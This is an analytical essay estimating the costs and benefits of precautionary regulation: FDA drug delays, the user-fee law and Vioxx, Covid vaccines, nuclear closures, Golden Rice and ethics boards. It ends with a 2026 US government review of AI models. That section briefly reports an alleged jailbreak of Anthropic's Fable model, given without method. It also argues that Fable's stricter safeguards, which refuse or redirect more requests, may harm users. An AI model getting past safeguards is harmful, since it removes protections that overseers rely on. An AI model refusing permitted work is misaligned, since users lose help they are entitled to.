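The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because Gieringer used a different baseline for each side. He counted the whole approval time as delay, as if the alternative were no review at all, but measured the benefit against foreign countries that had their own regulators. To be consistent, he should have either counted only the extra delay in America or included in the benefit all the harm that drugs would do with no review anywhere.

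Gieringer's figure is also a projection of the deaths a delay would cause, not a count of actual deaths. Most of the drugs he based it on won approval before 1962, when delays were short. He concedes that earlier approval does not bring every benefit sooner, since patients made little use of blood pressure drugs until public campaigns more than a decade after the first ones appeared. On the other hand, he left out non-fatal illness and the drugs that companies never brought to market.

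### The beta-blocker delay

Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, are a prominent example of drug lag. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Critics multiply that figure by the length of the delay, as Kazman did for misoprostol, so their estimate of lives lost depends heavily on when they say the delay began.

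| Delay counted | Deaths at 6,500 a year | Deaths at 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, from publication of the timolol trial | 3,800 | 5,800 |
| 3 years, the lag behind Britain for the first beta-blocker | 19,500 | 30,000 |
| 7 years, from the early clinical evidence of 1974 | 45,500 | 70,000 |
| 10 years | 65,000 | 100,000 |

The seven-month delay is the easiest to attribute to the FDA, because the trial had already shown that timolol worked. Gieringer also gives a total for the seven years from 1974, when Wardell says there was already clinical evidence that beta-blockers prevented second heart attacks. But early evidence can mislead, and researchers would have needed time to confirm it under any law.

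The three-year figure comes from propranolol, the first beta-blocker sold in America, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Britain did. That delay ended six years before the 1974 evidence, so multiplying it by the later estimate wrongly counts patients whom doctors did not yet know how to save. The highest total matches the title of a November 1981 Wall Street Journal editorial, "100,000 Killed". The delay would have to have begun in 1971 to reach that number at the FDA's higher rate.

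Like Kazman's figure, these totals assume full uptake. They also assume that no patient received a beta-blocker after a heart attack before the approval, although propranolol was already on sale and doctors could legally have prescribed it. Gieringer acknowledges this but says doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

### The estimate of 102 million deaths

A recent estimate is a thousand times larger than the editorial's. It attributes 102 million deaths between 1962 and 2024 to the rule that companies must prove effectiveness, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 million to 214 million. The estimate counts people who died for lack of a drug that had already passed its safety tests and that the FDA later approved. It assumes an average of 8.2 years between those tests and approval.

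Changing two assumptions removes almost all of the estimated 102 million deaths. The estimate assumes a delay of 8.2 years, but companies tested drugs before 1962 too, and Peltzman estimated that the law had added at least two years. Using two years reduces the total to about 25 million. The estimate also uses worldwide disease data, although Wardell's work shows that patients elsewhere did not always have to wait for the FDA. Americans are roughly one in twenty of the world's people, so counting only them would reduce the total further, to about 1.2 million. Gieringer's highest rate would give about 740,000 deaths over the same 62 years.

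Even the reduced figure relies on hindsight, because it includes only drugs that eventually won approval, and researchers needed trials to find out which those were. If patients could have taken every drug that had passed a safety test, many would have taken drugs that did not work, and some would have taken them instead of a better treatment.

The idea that new drugs save a great many lives is easier to defend. In *How many life years have new drugs saved*, the economist Frank Lichtenberg estimates that people in 2013 would have lost 2.16 times as many years of life before age 85 without the drugs launched after 1981. If that is roughly right, long delays to effective drugs do great harm, though the estimate does not show how much of the delay was avoidable.

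The same calculation adds 416 million future deaths by assuming that the law has delayed the end of most disease by 8.2 years. *Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis*, a related paper, assumes that enough research could eventually prevent 92.6% of deaths from disease. With about 150,000 deaths a day worldwide, that makes 51 million preventable deaths a year, or 416 million in 8.2 years. If research could prevent only 25% of deaths, the total would be 112 million. Both estimates assume that proving effectiveness only slows medical progress, but trials also steer researchers away from treatments that fail.

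### Does the United States still lag?

By the 2010s, US drug reviews were no longer slower than Europe's. Nicholas Downing, Audrey Zhang and Joseph Ross compared new medicines approved between 2011 and 2015 and found a median review time of 306 days at the FDA and 383 days at the European Medicines Agency. By then, companies had been paying fees for two decades to fund faster American reviews. These approvals are more than ten years old, so the comparison may not hold in 2026.

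Review times also leave out the years of testing before review, where the United States may be behind China. *The Forgotten Files Project* (Teslo, 2025) cites reports that Chinese start-ups begin clinical trials within 18 months of their founding, while American ones take several years. China simplified its drug rules in 2015 and has since overtaken the United States in the number of active trials. Teslo credits the more flexible rules, but China has also spent tens of billions of dollars on research and development. Starting trials sooner also may not get new medicines to Chinese patients sooner.

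## Did faster drug review save more lives than it cost?

The United States sped up its drug reviews through the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and the agency hires more reviewers and commits to deadlines. The law did not change the required standard of evidence, so researchers have used it to study the benefits and harms of faster review.

### How the user-fee law works

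The first deadlines were 12 months for a standard drug and six months for a "priority" drug, meaning one that significantly improves on existing treatments or treats a disease with no satisfactory treatment. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, the standard deadline fell to ten months. The FDA aims to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications, and it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it fell short.

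The FDA can meet the deadline by either approving a drug or sending a refusal letter. A company that receives a refusal can answer the objections and start another round of review, so total review times often exceed the deadline. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average total review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Some of that improvement probably came from the extra staff rather than the deadlines.

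### The case that speed saved lives

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) compared the value of getting drugs sooner with the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. As Peltzman did in 1973, it used sales data to estimate how much drugs were worth to patients beyond their price, and it added the companies' profits. If a drug produces $100 million of these benefits a year and arrives six months early, the gain is about $50 million.

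They found that the law benefited companies by $7 billion to $11 billion and patients by $7 billion to $20 billion, depending on how far patents let companies raise prices. The total was $14 billion to $31 billion, which they equated to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. A 2005 draft had put the lower estimate at 180,000 life-years.

The researchers evidently converted dollars into life-years at $100,000 each, since dividing the dollar totals by the life-years gives that figure at both ends of the range. The life-years therefore don't count extra years that patients lived. The dollar totals also include company profit, and patients' own share would convert to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years.

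Philipson and colleagues estimated that the withdrawn drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000 life-years. They called this an "extreme upper bound" because they had attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Their smallest estimate of the gain was still two and a half times this figure. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, credits the study with encouraging deregulation at the FDA under George W. Bush and later under Donald Trump, when Philipson worked in the White House.

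### Recounting the deaths from Vioxx

The weak point in that upper bound is the number of deaths. Philipson and colleagues took it from the FDA's database of suspected side effects, which relies on patients, doctors and companies to send in reports. Most side effects are never reported to such databases, and the FDA warns researchers not to use its own to estimate how often a side effect occurs.

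The database suggested 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller and one of nine withdrawn drugs in the study. A 2024 recalculation replaced that figure with one based on a 2005 study by David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues. They compared Californian patients who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers, and estimated how many extra heart attacks Vioxx had caused nationwide.

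| Step | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra heart attacks | 88,000 | 140,000 |
| Deaths, if 44% were fatal | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Life-years lost, at 16.2 per death | 627,264 | 997,920 |
| Value of a life-year | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Discount rate | 9% | 3% |
| Value of the life-years lost | $32 billion | $232 billion |
| Gain from faster review | $31 billion | $31 billion |
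| Net loss | $1 billion | $201 billion |

The discount rate reduces the value of years further in the future. At 9%, a typical victim's 16 lost years count as about eight. Both columns use the highest estimate of the law's benefits. With the lowest estimate, $14 billion, the net loss would be $18 billion to $218 billion.

Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, disputed Graham's estimate of the death toll, saying that "these are not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model. That objection would apply equally to every estimate of deaths caused by drug lag, so a better question is whether the model's inputs are right.

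The result depends heavily on the assumption that 44% of the heart attacks were fatal. That rate would be far too high for patients who reached hospital, but Graham's study also covered sudden cardiac deaths, which often happen elsewhere. If the true rate were half as high, the lower estimate of the harm would fall to $16 billion, and the law could have a net benefit of $15 billion. The side-effect reports provide a rough check. Reviews of reporting systems have found that, for some types of drug, about 94% of side effects go unreported. If that were true of deaths from Vioxx, the 1,349 in the database would imply about 22,500. This is well below Graham's range, but it would still mean a loss of about 364,000 life-years from Vioxx alone, more than six times the supposed upper bound for all nine drugs.

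### How much of the harm was due to speed?

A larger problem is that the recalculation attributes all the harm from Vioxx to the user-fee law. If the FDA would have approved the drug anyway after a slower review, the law caused only the harm that came from approving it sooner. The next table shows how much of the harm would have to come from faster approval to cancel out the law's benefits. The middle column combines the higher death toll with the lower value of a life-year.

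| Gain from faster review | Harm of $32 billion | Harm of $77 billion | Harm of $232 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 billion | 43% | 18% | 6% |
| $31 billion | 96% | 40% | 13% |

Suppose a slower review would have had a one-in-five chance of keeping Vioxx off the market. Faster review would then account for 20% of the expected harm, which would be enough to cancel its benefits in three of the six cases.

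The history of Vioxx suggests that a slower review would probably have delayed the drug without stopping it. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, about six months after its maker, Merck, applied. Average review times had fallen by 14 months, and adding those months back would have moved the decision to July 2000. By then Merck had results from a large trial in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller. When the FDA received those results, it left Vioxx on sale and added a warning to the label in 2002, though a reviewer who saw them before approval might have refused the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a second trial.

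If Vioxx had arrived 14 months later and still been withdrawn when it was, it would have been on sale for about a fifth less time. That is close to the one-in-five case, so the answer again depends on the death toll and the value of a life-year one accepts. The recalculation shows that the "extreme upper bound" was much too low, because a single drug probably exceeded it several times over, but not that faster review did more harm than good.

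### Do deadlines lead to careless approvals?

Faster review might also do harm just before a deadline. Reviewers may hurry in the last few weeks, and the drugs they approve then may be less safe than others.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of the drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having a serious problem if its maker withdrew it or if it received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, agency official Douglas Throckmorton also objected that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

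Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings and said that the FDA had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those rates amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably. The 88 drugs were only 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined the deadline period differently.

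A later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by showing that deadlines change when the FDA acts. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the law.

They then examined 337 drugs, allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty, the company's experience and the type of review. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

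The suggested cause is a rushed final stage of review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label, including its warnings. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time for this work. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee.

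FDA economists disputed this study too. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that its data contained clear errors and that it omitted obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added other variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The agency had an interest in that conclusion, but the result plausibly depends on such details because there were so few withdrawals to analyse.

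*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids some of these difficulties by looking at dates that have no official importance. It finds that regulators approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. About 15% of American approvals come in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals rise before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asian countries. The most likely explanation is that officials want to finish pending work before a holiday or the end of a month or year.

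Drugs approved in these busy periods later had more reported side effects, including deaths. These drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a decision in December. The pattern was also stronger in years when the regulator had approved few drugs before December, as expected if haste were the cause. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They call this estimate rough, and it relies on side-effect reports, which are incomplete and more numerous for popular drugs.

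Studies of overall review speed have had mixed results. In 2008 Mary Olson linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects, while Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no significant link using the same kind of reports.

Even if approvals just before a deadline are less safe, the benefits of speed may have outweighed the harm, as Carpenter and colleagues accept. Cohen and colleagues add that if regulators are normally too strict, a hurried review might bring them closer to the right standard, though there would be no reason to relax the standard only in December. These studies suggest that the way an agency schedules its work can make its approvals less safe, and that changing the schedule might recover some of that safety without making the average patient wait longer.

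### Covid-19 vaccines

The user-fee studies cover ordinary years, when one month's delay to one drug affects a limited number of people. In a pandemic, delaying a vaccine can do far more harm. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020 and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. This was very fast by normal standards. In March the head of the US infectious disease institute had told senators that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half.

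Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimates that a further six months' delay would have cost the United States $0.47 trillion in preventable deaths. He assumes 500,000 Covid deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, so the delay means 225,000 preventable deaths. He values each at $2.1 million, well below the usual figure of about $10 million, because most victims were old or already ill and lost about four years of healthy life on average.

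That figure leaves out everything people gave up to avoid infection. Mulligan's second method includes those losses, starting from an estimate that a complete shutdown of non-essential activity costs $4.3 trillion every six months. *Economic Activity and the Value of Medical Innovation during a Pandemic* derives this estimate from about $9 trillion of lost production a year, subtracting $2 trillion for work that moved into homes and black markets and adding $1.5 trillion because people could do less with their time at home.

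Mulligan then assumes that a vaccine would raise private production by 3% to 10% and reduce deaths by 33% to 67%. He keeps the reduction in deaths below 90% because vaccinated people go out more. On these assumptions, a six-month delay costs $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion. He chose the percentages as plausible values and did not measure them, but even his lowest total is more than 20 times the highest estimate of the user-fee law's gains.

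Mulligan also argues that people who cannot get an approved treatment turn to substitutes that no regulator has checked. During the pandemic, these included closing schools and cancelling medical appointments. About 20% of adults put off care for a serious health problem. Many school districts would not reopen classrooms until teachers were vaccinated, so delaying the vaccine also meant students missed more teaching. A full accounting would include these harms, though school boards share responsibility for them with the FDA.

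The six-month delay is hypothetical. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorisation on 20 November. The FDA then took three weeks to decide. At Mulligan's rate of 450,000 preventable deaths a year, three weeks is about 26,000 deaths. In October, the agency had also asked companies for about two months of safety data on a typical volunteer, which may have delayed the applications.

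Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Math of FDA Delay* (2020) that the months it took to vaccinate the public did not make three weeks at the start matter less. His reason is the one Kazman gave about misoprostol: a delay postpones every stage of adoption. If a vaccine saves 1,000 lives on its first day and 2,000 on every later day of the pandemic, starting one day late still means 2,000 fewer lives saved.

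Tabarrok acknowledges that a delay might allow faster vaccination afterwards, but he doubts that this one did, because millions of doses were ready by late October. Those stored doses could also weaken his argument, because if factories keep producing while the FDA deliberates, people can receive the accumulated doses quickly after approval. When production limits the pace of vaccination, the delay mainly harms the people who would have received the first doses, and later recipients may lose little time. The figure of 26,000 is therefore probably too high, although the first doses went to people at especially high risk.

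### Could the vaccines have arrived earlier still?

A much earlier vaccine would have required either a faster kind of trial or approval before the main trials had finished. Approving vaccines without those results would have been a gamble. With hindsight, the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were good bets, but CureVac's vaccine, which used similar technology, turned out to be less than 50% effective.

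In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them instead of waiting for them to catch the disease naturally. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (2020), by Donald Berry, Andrew Lo and colleagues, compared this approach with other designs by simulating 504 combinations of assumptions. Challenge trials did best if researchers could set them up quickly or if the virus was spreading slowly. In those conditions they prevented about 8,000 more American deaths than the next best design. In most other cases an adaptive trial, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, did better. When infections are common, an ordinary trial produces results quickly anyway.

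Faster approval could also have made people less willing to be vaccinated. An article on Econlib argues that the more the public distrusts a vaccine, the more rigorous the testing may have to be to persuade people to take it. On this view, politicians who pressed for speed may have slowed the spread of immunity. The concern is reasonable, but the benefit of vaccinating people sooner was large. Tabarrok's testimony to Congress, *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021*, published by the Mercatus Center, valued three billion courses of vaccine in 2021 at $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 each. If that estimate is right, extra testing would have to persuade a great many people to justify a long wait.

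### One large error and the average

In a hypothetical example, faster review brings 100 drugs to market early. Ninety-nine of them gain 3,000 life-years each, and the other loses 600,000. The typical drug does good, but together they lose about 300,000 life-years. If one drug in every 100 is this harmful, a researcher who studies 50 chosen at random has about a 60% chance of including no such drug and would then conclude that speed is plainly beneficial. The harmful drug's loss in this example is slightly below the lower estimate for Vioxx.

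Delay can produce equally rare and extreme losses. Mulligan points out that dangerous pandemics come only once or twice a century and that none occurred during the years Peltzman studied. On Mulligan's figures, a six-month delay to the Covid-19 vaccines would have led to the loss of about 920,000 years of healthy life, roughly the upper estimate for Vioxx. A study of only ordinary drugs would leave out losses on this scale, just as a study without Vioxx would leave out the worst harm from approvals.

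Both products were going to reach millions of people, so any mistake about them would be serious. But delaying the Covid-19 vaccine would do more harm than delaying Vioxx, because arthritis patients could take older painkillers while the FDA asked more questions, whereas Americans in December 2020 had no other Covid-19 vaccine to take.

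## What have precautionary rules cost in nuclear power, crops, medical research and AI models?

As in drug approval, the harm from a refusal in these fields depends on what people use instead. A country that closes its nuclear power stations has to replace their electricity, often with power from coal. Children who cannot get a vitamin-enriched rice may get the vitamin from capsules or go without. Researchers have estimated the losses from precaution in nuclear power, crops and medical research. Critics also describe losses from the US government's review of AI models, which began in 2026, but nobody has measured them.

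### Nuclear power after Fukushima

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the German government ordered almost half of the country's nuclear plants to shut immediately and planned to close the rest by 2022. Closures are easier to study than refusals to license new plants, because researchers know how much electricity the closed plants produced.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, estimates the effects of closing the country's nuclear plants, using hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The estimated cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning more fossil fuel.

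In an earlier draft, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated a higher cost, about $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the draft's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which accounted for over 70% of that cost. That works out to at least $7.6 million per death.

Closing the plants also removed the risk of an accident at them. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to overestimate the chance or cost of an accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile. If a major accident would cost Germany €300 billion, the closures would be worthwhile only if they prevented at least one such accident every 100 years, using the lowest estimate of the closures' cost, or one every 38 years, using the highest.

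Estimates of the risk vary widely. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that defends precaution, cites a 1975 study of American reactors that put the chance of an accident like the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. For eight reactors, about as many as Germany closed at once, that means one accident every 31 to 3,100 years. Three Mile Island released little radiation, so an accident costing hundreds of billions should be rarer still. The closures therefore look like a mistake, though less clearly than they would from the pollution figures alone.

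Japan stopped its reactors too, and the fossil fuels that replaced them made electricity more expensive. According to *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, the higher prices led to more deaths because people used less heating in very cold weather. If the pattern they found held across the country, these deaths probably outnumbered those from the accident within four years. The paper attributes 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and cites a projection of 130 from radiation. To exceed that total of 1,362 in four years, the higher prices would have had to kill at least 340 people a year.

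Closing reactors in 2011 could not undo an accident that had already happened, so the closures should be judged by how many future accidents they prevented. On these figures, they saved lives only if Japan would otherwise have had another accident like Fukushima every four years, and the country had run commercial reactors for about 45 years before the first. The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out the homes and farmland that people lost around the plant. It also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would count against the closures.

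The evacuation, itself a precaution, caused about 90% of the deaths attributed to the accident. Some evacuees would have died of radiation if they had stayed, but judging by these numbers, officials seem to have moved too many frail people, or moved them badly.

Critics blame precaution for the lack of new reactors in the United States after Three Mile Island, but Hansen and Tickner point out that utilities had begun to cancel projects years earlier. Of 191 plants planned or under construction in the mid-1970s, utilities had deferred 122 and cancelled nine by late 1975. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Regulators may still bear some responsibility, since regulation can make a plant more expensive to build, but nobody can count every missing reactor as a wrongful rejection when economic conditions also played a part.

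American politicians have since accepted part of the critics' case. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to adopt a mission of licensing reactors without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. An executive order of May 2025 called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and gave the commission until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. Like the drug deadlines of 1992, these deadlines may lead reviewers who are short of time to rush their reviews or reject applications.

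### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype by 1999, but most countries require genetically engineered crops to pass safety reviews that ordinary new varieties do not face.

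Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimate that India lost at least 1.4 million life-years between 2002 and 2012 because Golden Rice was delayed. These are disability-adjusted life-years, which combine the years lost to early death with a fraction of the years people live with an illness or disability. India loses about 2.3 million of them a year to vitamin A deficiency. The researchers used the more pessimistic of two earlier forecasts, in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 a year, or 9%. That comes to about 2 million over ten years, or 1.4 million after discounting.

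They also calculated how large a drawback the Indian government must have seen in Golden Rice to justify waiting. Without counting any such drawback, introducing the rice in 2002 was worth $2.76 billion. Waiting was worth $1.07 billion, assuming the government expected to wait about ten years for more information and saw a 50% chance that its worries would prove unfounded. Waiting therefore made sense only if the government saw a further cost of at least $1.7 billion in approving the crop, which is 85 times the cost of introducing it. This further cost could include political trouble as well as possible harm.

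Wesseler and Zilberman treat the $1.7 billion as a measure of the opponents' power. Their model also suggests that opponents have the most influence when they raise new objections just before a decision, because a government that expects to settle a doubt soon loses little by waiting.

All these figures assume that farmers could have grown Golden Rice in 2002. Critics, including the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the journalist Tom Philpott, objected that breeders had still not finished it more than a decade later. If so, the government had no finished crop to approve, and the $1.7 billion does not measure the cost of delaying approval.

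Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that experienced breeders had expected the crop by 2002 and that regulation was one reason it was late. Regulators separately approve each "event", or particular insertion of the new genes. Breeders could have added the genes to many local varieties at once, but getting approval for each would have been very expensive, so they chose one event and crossed it into local varieties. This takes years and can fail if they choose badly. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading version had yielded less than local varieties in Philippine field trials.

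This is a good reply, but it does not justify the full estimate of 1.4 million life-years. Breeding would have taken some time under any rules, and each year of delay that had another cause reduces the loss by roughly a tenth. The estimate is therefore probably too high, even though the forecast of the crop's health benefits was cautious.

Critics also said that other sources of vitamin A made Golden Rice unnecessary. The Philippines did reduce vitamin A deficiency by other means, but it remained common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Earlier research on India put the cost of Golden Rice at $3 to $19 for each healthy year saved, less than the alternatives.

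In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice. Its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, relying on the precautionary principle. India had not approved the crop when Wesseler and Zilberman replied to their critics. They wrote that opposition there was so strong that the government was not considering it.

### Ethics review of medical research

Hyman's *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* explains that US federal rules require an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, to oversee all federally funded research on human subjects. A committee that delays a successful trial also delays the treatment for everyone who would have received it.

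Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider devised a method for counting the resulting deaths and applied it to ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in heart attack patients. British doctors could enrol a patient after briefly mentioning the research, but American patients had to sign a 1,750-word consent form. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States only 400. If American hospitals had recruited as many patients a month as British ones, the trial would have finished eight months sooner.

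Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation. Each month, 19,633 American heart attack patients were suitable for the treatment, which reduced their risk of death by 5.6 percentage points. They assumed that 75% of suitable patients would have received the treatment, which gives about 6,500 deaths over the eight-month delay.

The 75% figure improves on Kazman's estimates of deaths during FDA reviews, which assumed that every patient would get the new drug. The length of the delay is much less certain. If the United States had recruited as many patients per capita as Britain, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, and the same formula would give about 16,000 deaths.

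Hunter's best objection is that the delay came from asking patients for informed consent, which researchers have a duty to do whether or not a committee requires it. On this view, the deaths resulted from the ethical standard rather than the review. But a shorter consent form might have satisfied the same duty, so some of the delay may still have been unnecessary.

Hunter applied the formula to New South Wales to estimate how many deaths review alone might cause. Applications there spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, including 32 days when researchers had the application, presumably to make changes. A 77-day delay to a trial as important as ISIS-2 would lead to 2,087 deaths. Hunter does not think a typical review causes that many, since most trials offer far smaller benefits and delaying a trial of a useless treatment causes no deaths.

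He also argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so they complete about as much research as they would without review. Review therefore need not reduce the number of discoveries, but patients would still get each one 77 days late, like those in Gieringer's imaginary country, which is always a year behind on new drugs.

Christie and colleagues had used similar reasoning to estimate the effect of reviewing cancer trials in Australia. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by roughly 1% a year, or 360 lives. A two-month review would delay progress by a sixth of a year, which would mean 60 lives lost. This method is weak because it attributes all the improvement to trials that Australian committees had delayed, although some of it came from foreign research, earlier diagnosis or less smoking.

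Researchers still disagree about whether ethics review delays trials at all. Min-Fu Tsan says there is no evidence of delay and that a 2018 rule solved any earlier problem by letting one board review a study at many sites. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, Pearce (2026) replies by citing an experiment in faster review that cut the time taken from 63 days to 19. This is good evidence that much of the wait was avoidable, at least at that institution. He also cites a median of 216 days from a project's first planning call to approval, but that includes time the researchers spent preparing.

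Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the burden is real but that nobody can validly estimate its size. The exception was multi-site research, where review by several local boards probably did impose a burden.

The benefits are no better measured. Committees' decision letters suggest that most of the harms they prevent are minor, according to Hunter, and people can disagree about whether the committee was right. Astral Codex Ten's review of Whitney's later book about ethics boards reports the conclusion that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. So large a gap is plausible if the boards have delayed even a few trials like ISIS-2, but the evidence is too thin to support either number.

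### The US review of AI models in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced AI models. The framework gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the order states that no licence is required. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

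The export controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes this kind of review, says nobody in the industry had expected the government to use export controls this way.

The government's stated reason was safety. Cato says another private organisation had made claims about a "jailbreak" of Fable, a way around the model's safeguards. It says officials relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert report, and that Anthropic believed it had already received assurances from government testers. This is a critic's account, and the government may have had evidence that it could not publish without helping attackers, but outsiders cannot check. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release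 Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials were still withholding details in early November.

According to Cato, businesses around the world lost tools they relied on, companies cannot tell what would make a model safe enough to release, and officials can use that uncertainty to punish firms they dislike. Cato thinks the arrangement may be worse than an "FDA for AI", because the FDA has to give technical reasons that a company can challenge. Carpenter and Ezell had doubted that the FDA's methods would suit AI, whereas Cato objects that the government took on the FDA's power without its procedures.

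Estimating the loss would require knowing what people did with Fable and Mythos, and how much worse they did with other models during the 19 days. Someone who switched to a nearly equal model lost little, but a researcher whose project depended on the better model may have lost weeks. The loss also continues, because Fable came back with stricter safeguards that pass requests to a weaker model more often. Over a year, these safeguards could harm users more than the shutdown did.

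The benefit is just as hard to estimate. It depends on whether the jailbreak worked, whether anyone would have used it to do serious damage before Anthropic could fix it, and whether that person could have done the same damage with another model. Outsiders can't judge any of this without the government's evidence.

Anthropic's customers knew what they had lost because some of them were already using the models, unlike patients who could benefit from a drug they don't know exists. The company could cite this obvious disruption when it negotiated. People who would have benefited from an earlier full release of GPT-5.6 had less reason to notice what they were missing.

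### How often do regulators raise false alarms?

Critics of precaution naturally write about the cases where it seems to have done the most harm. To test such claims, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators or campaigners of exaggerating a danger to health or the environment. They compared each accusation with reviews by scientific bodies and other published research.

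They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if officials had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more on their scale) that the danger did not exist. They call these cases "false positives", although in drug statistics the term means a wrongful approval.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
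| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| Officials never regulated it | 11 |
| The critics had overlooked other dangers | 7 |
| Reducing one danger would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The 28 real dangers include acid rain, asbestos in schools and damage to the ozone layer. The people who compiled lists of supposed scares were wrong about the danger seven times as often as the study could show them to be right.

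Only one of the four false alarms, over food irradiation, involved withholding approval. Irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects in food. The FDA approved some uses in the early 1960s, but in 1968 it withdrew permission for canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It allowed no further uses until the early 1980s, by which time a World Health Organization review had found the process safe. By one American estimate, irradiating 10% of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

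Hansen and Tickner think consumers lost little, because better hygiene could also prevent food poisoning and many shoppers did not want irradiated food. Their point about hygiene is only partly convincing. Food companies could have improved hygiene during those years, but people still fell ill when companies did not.

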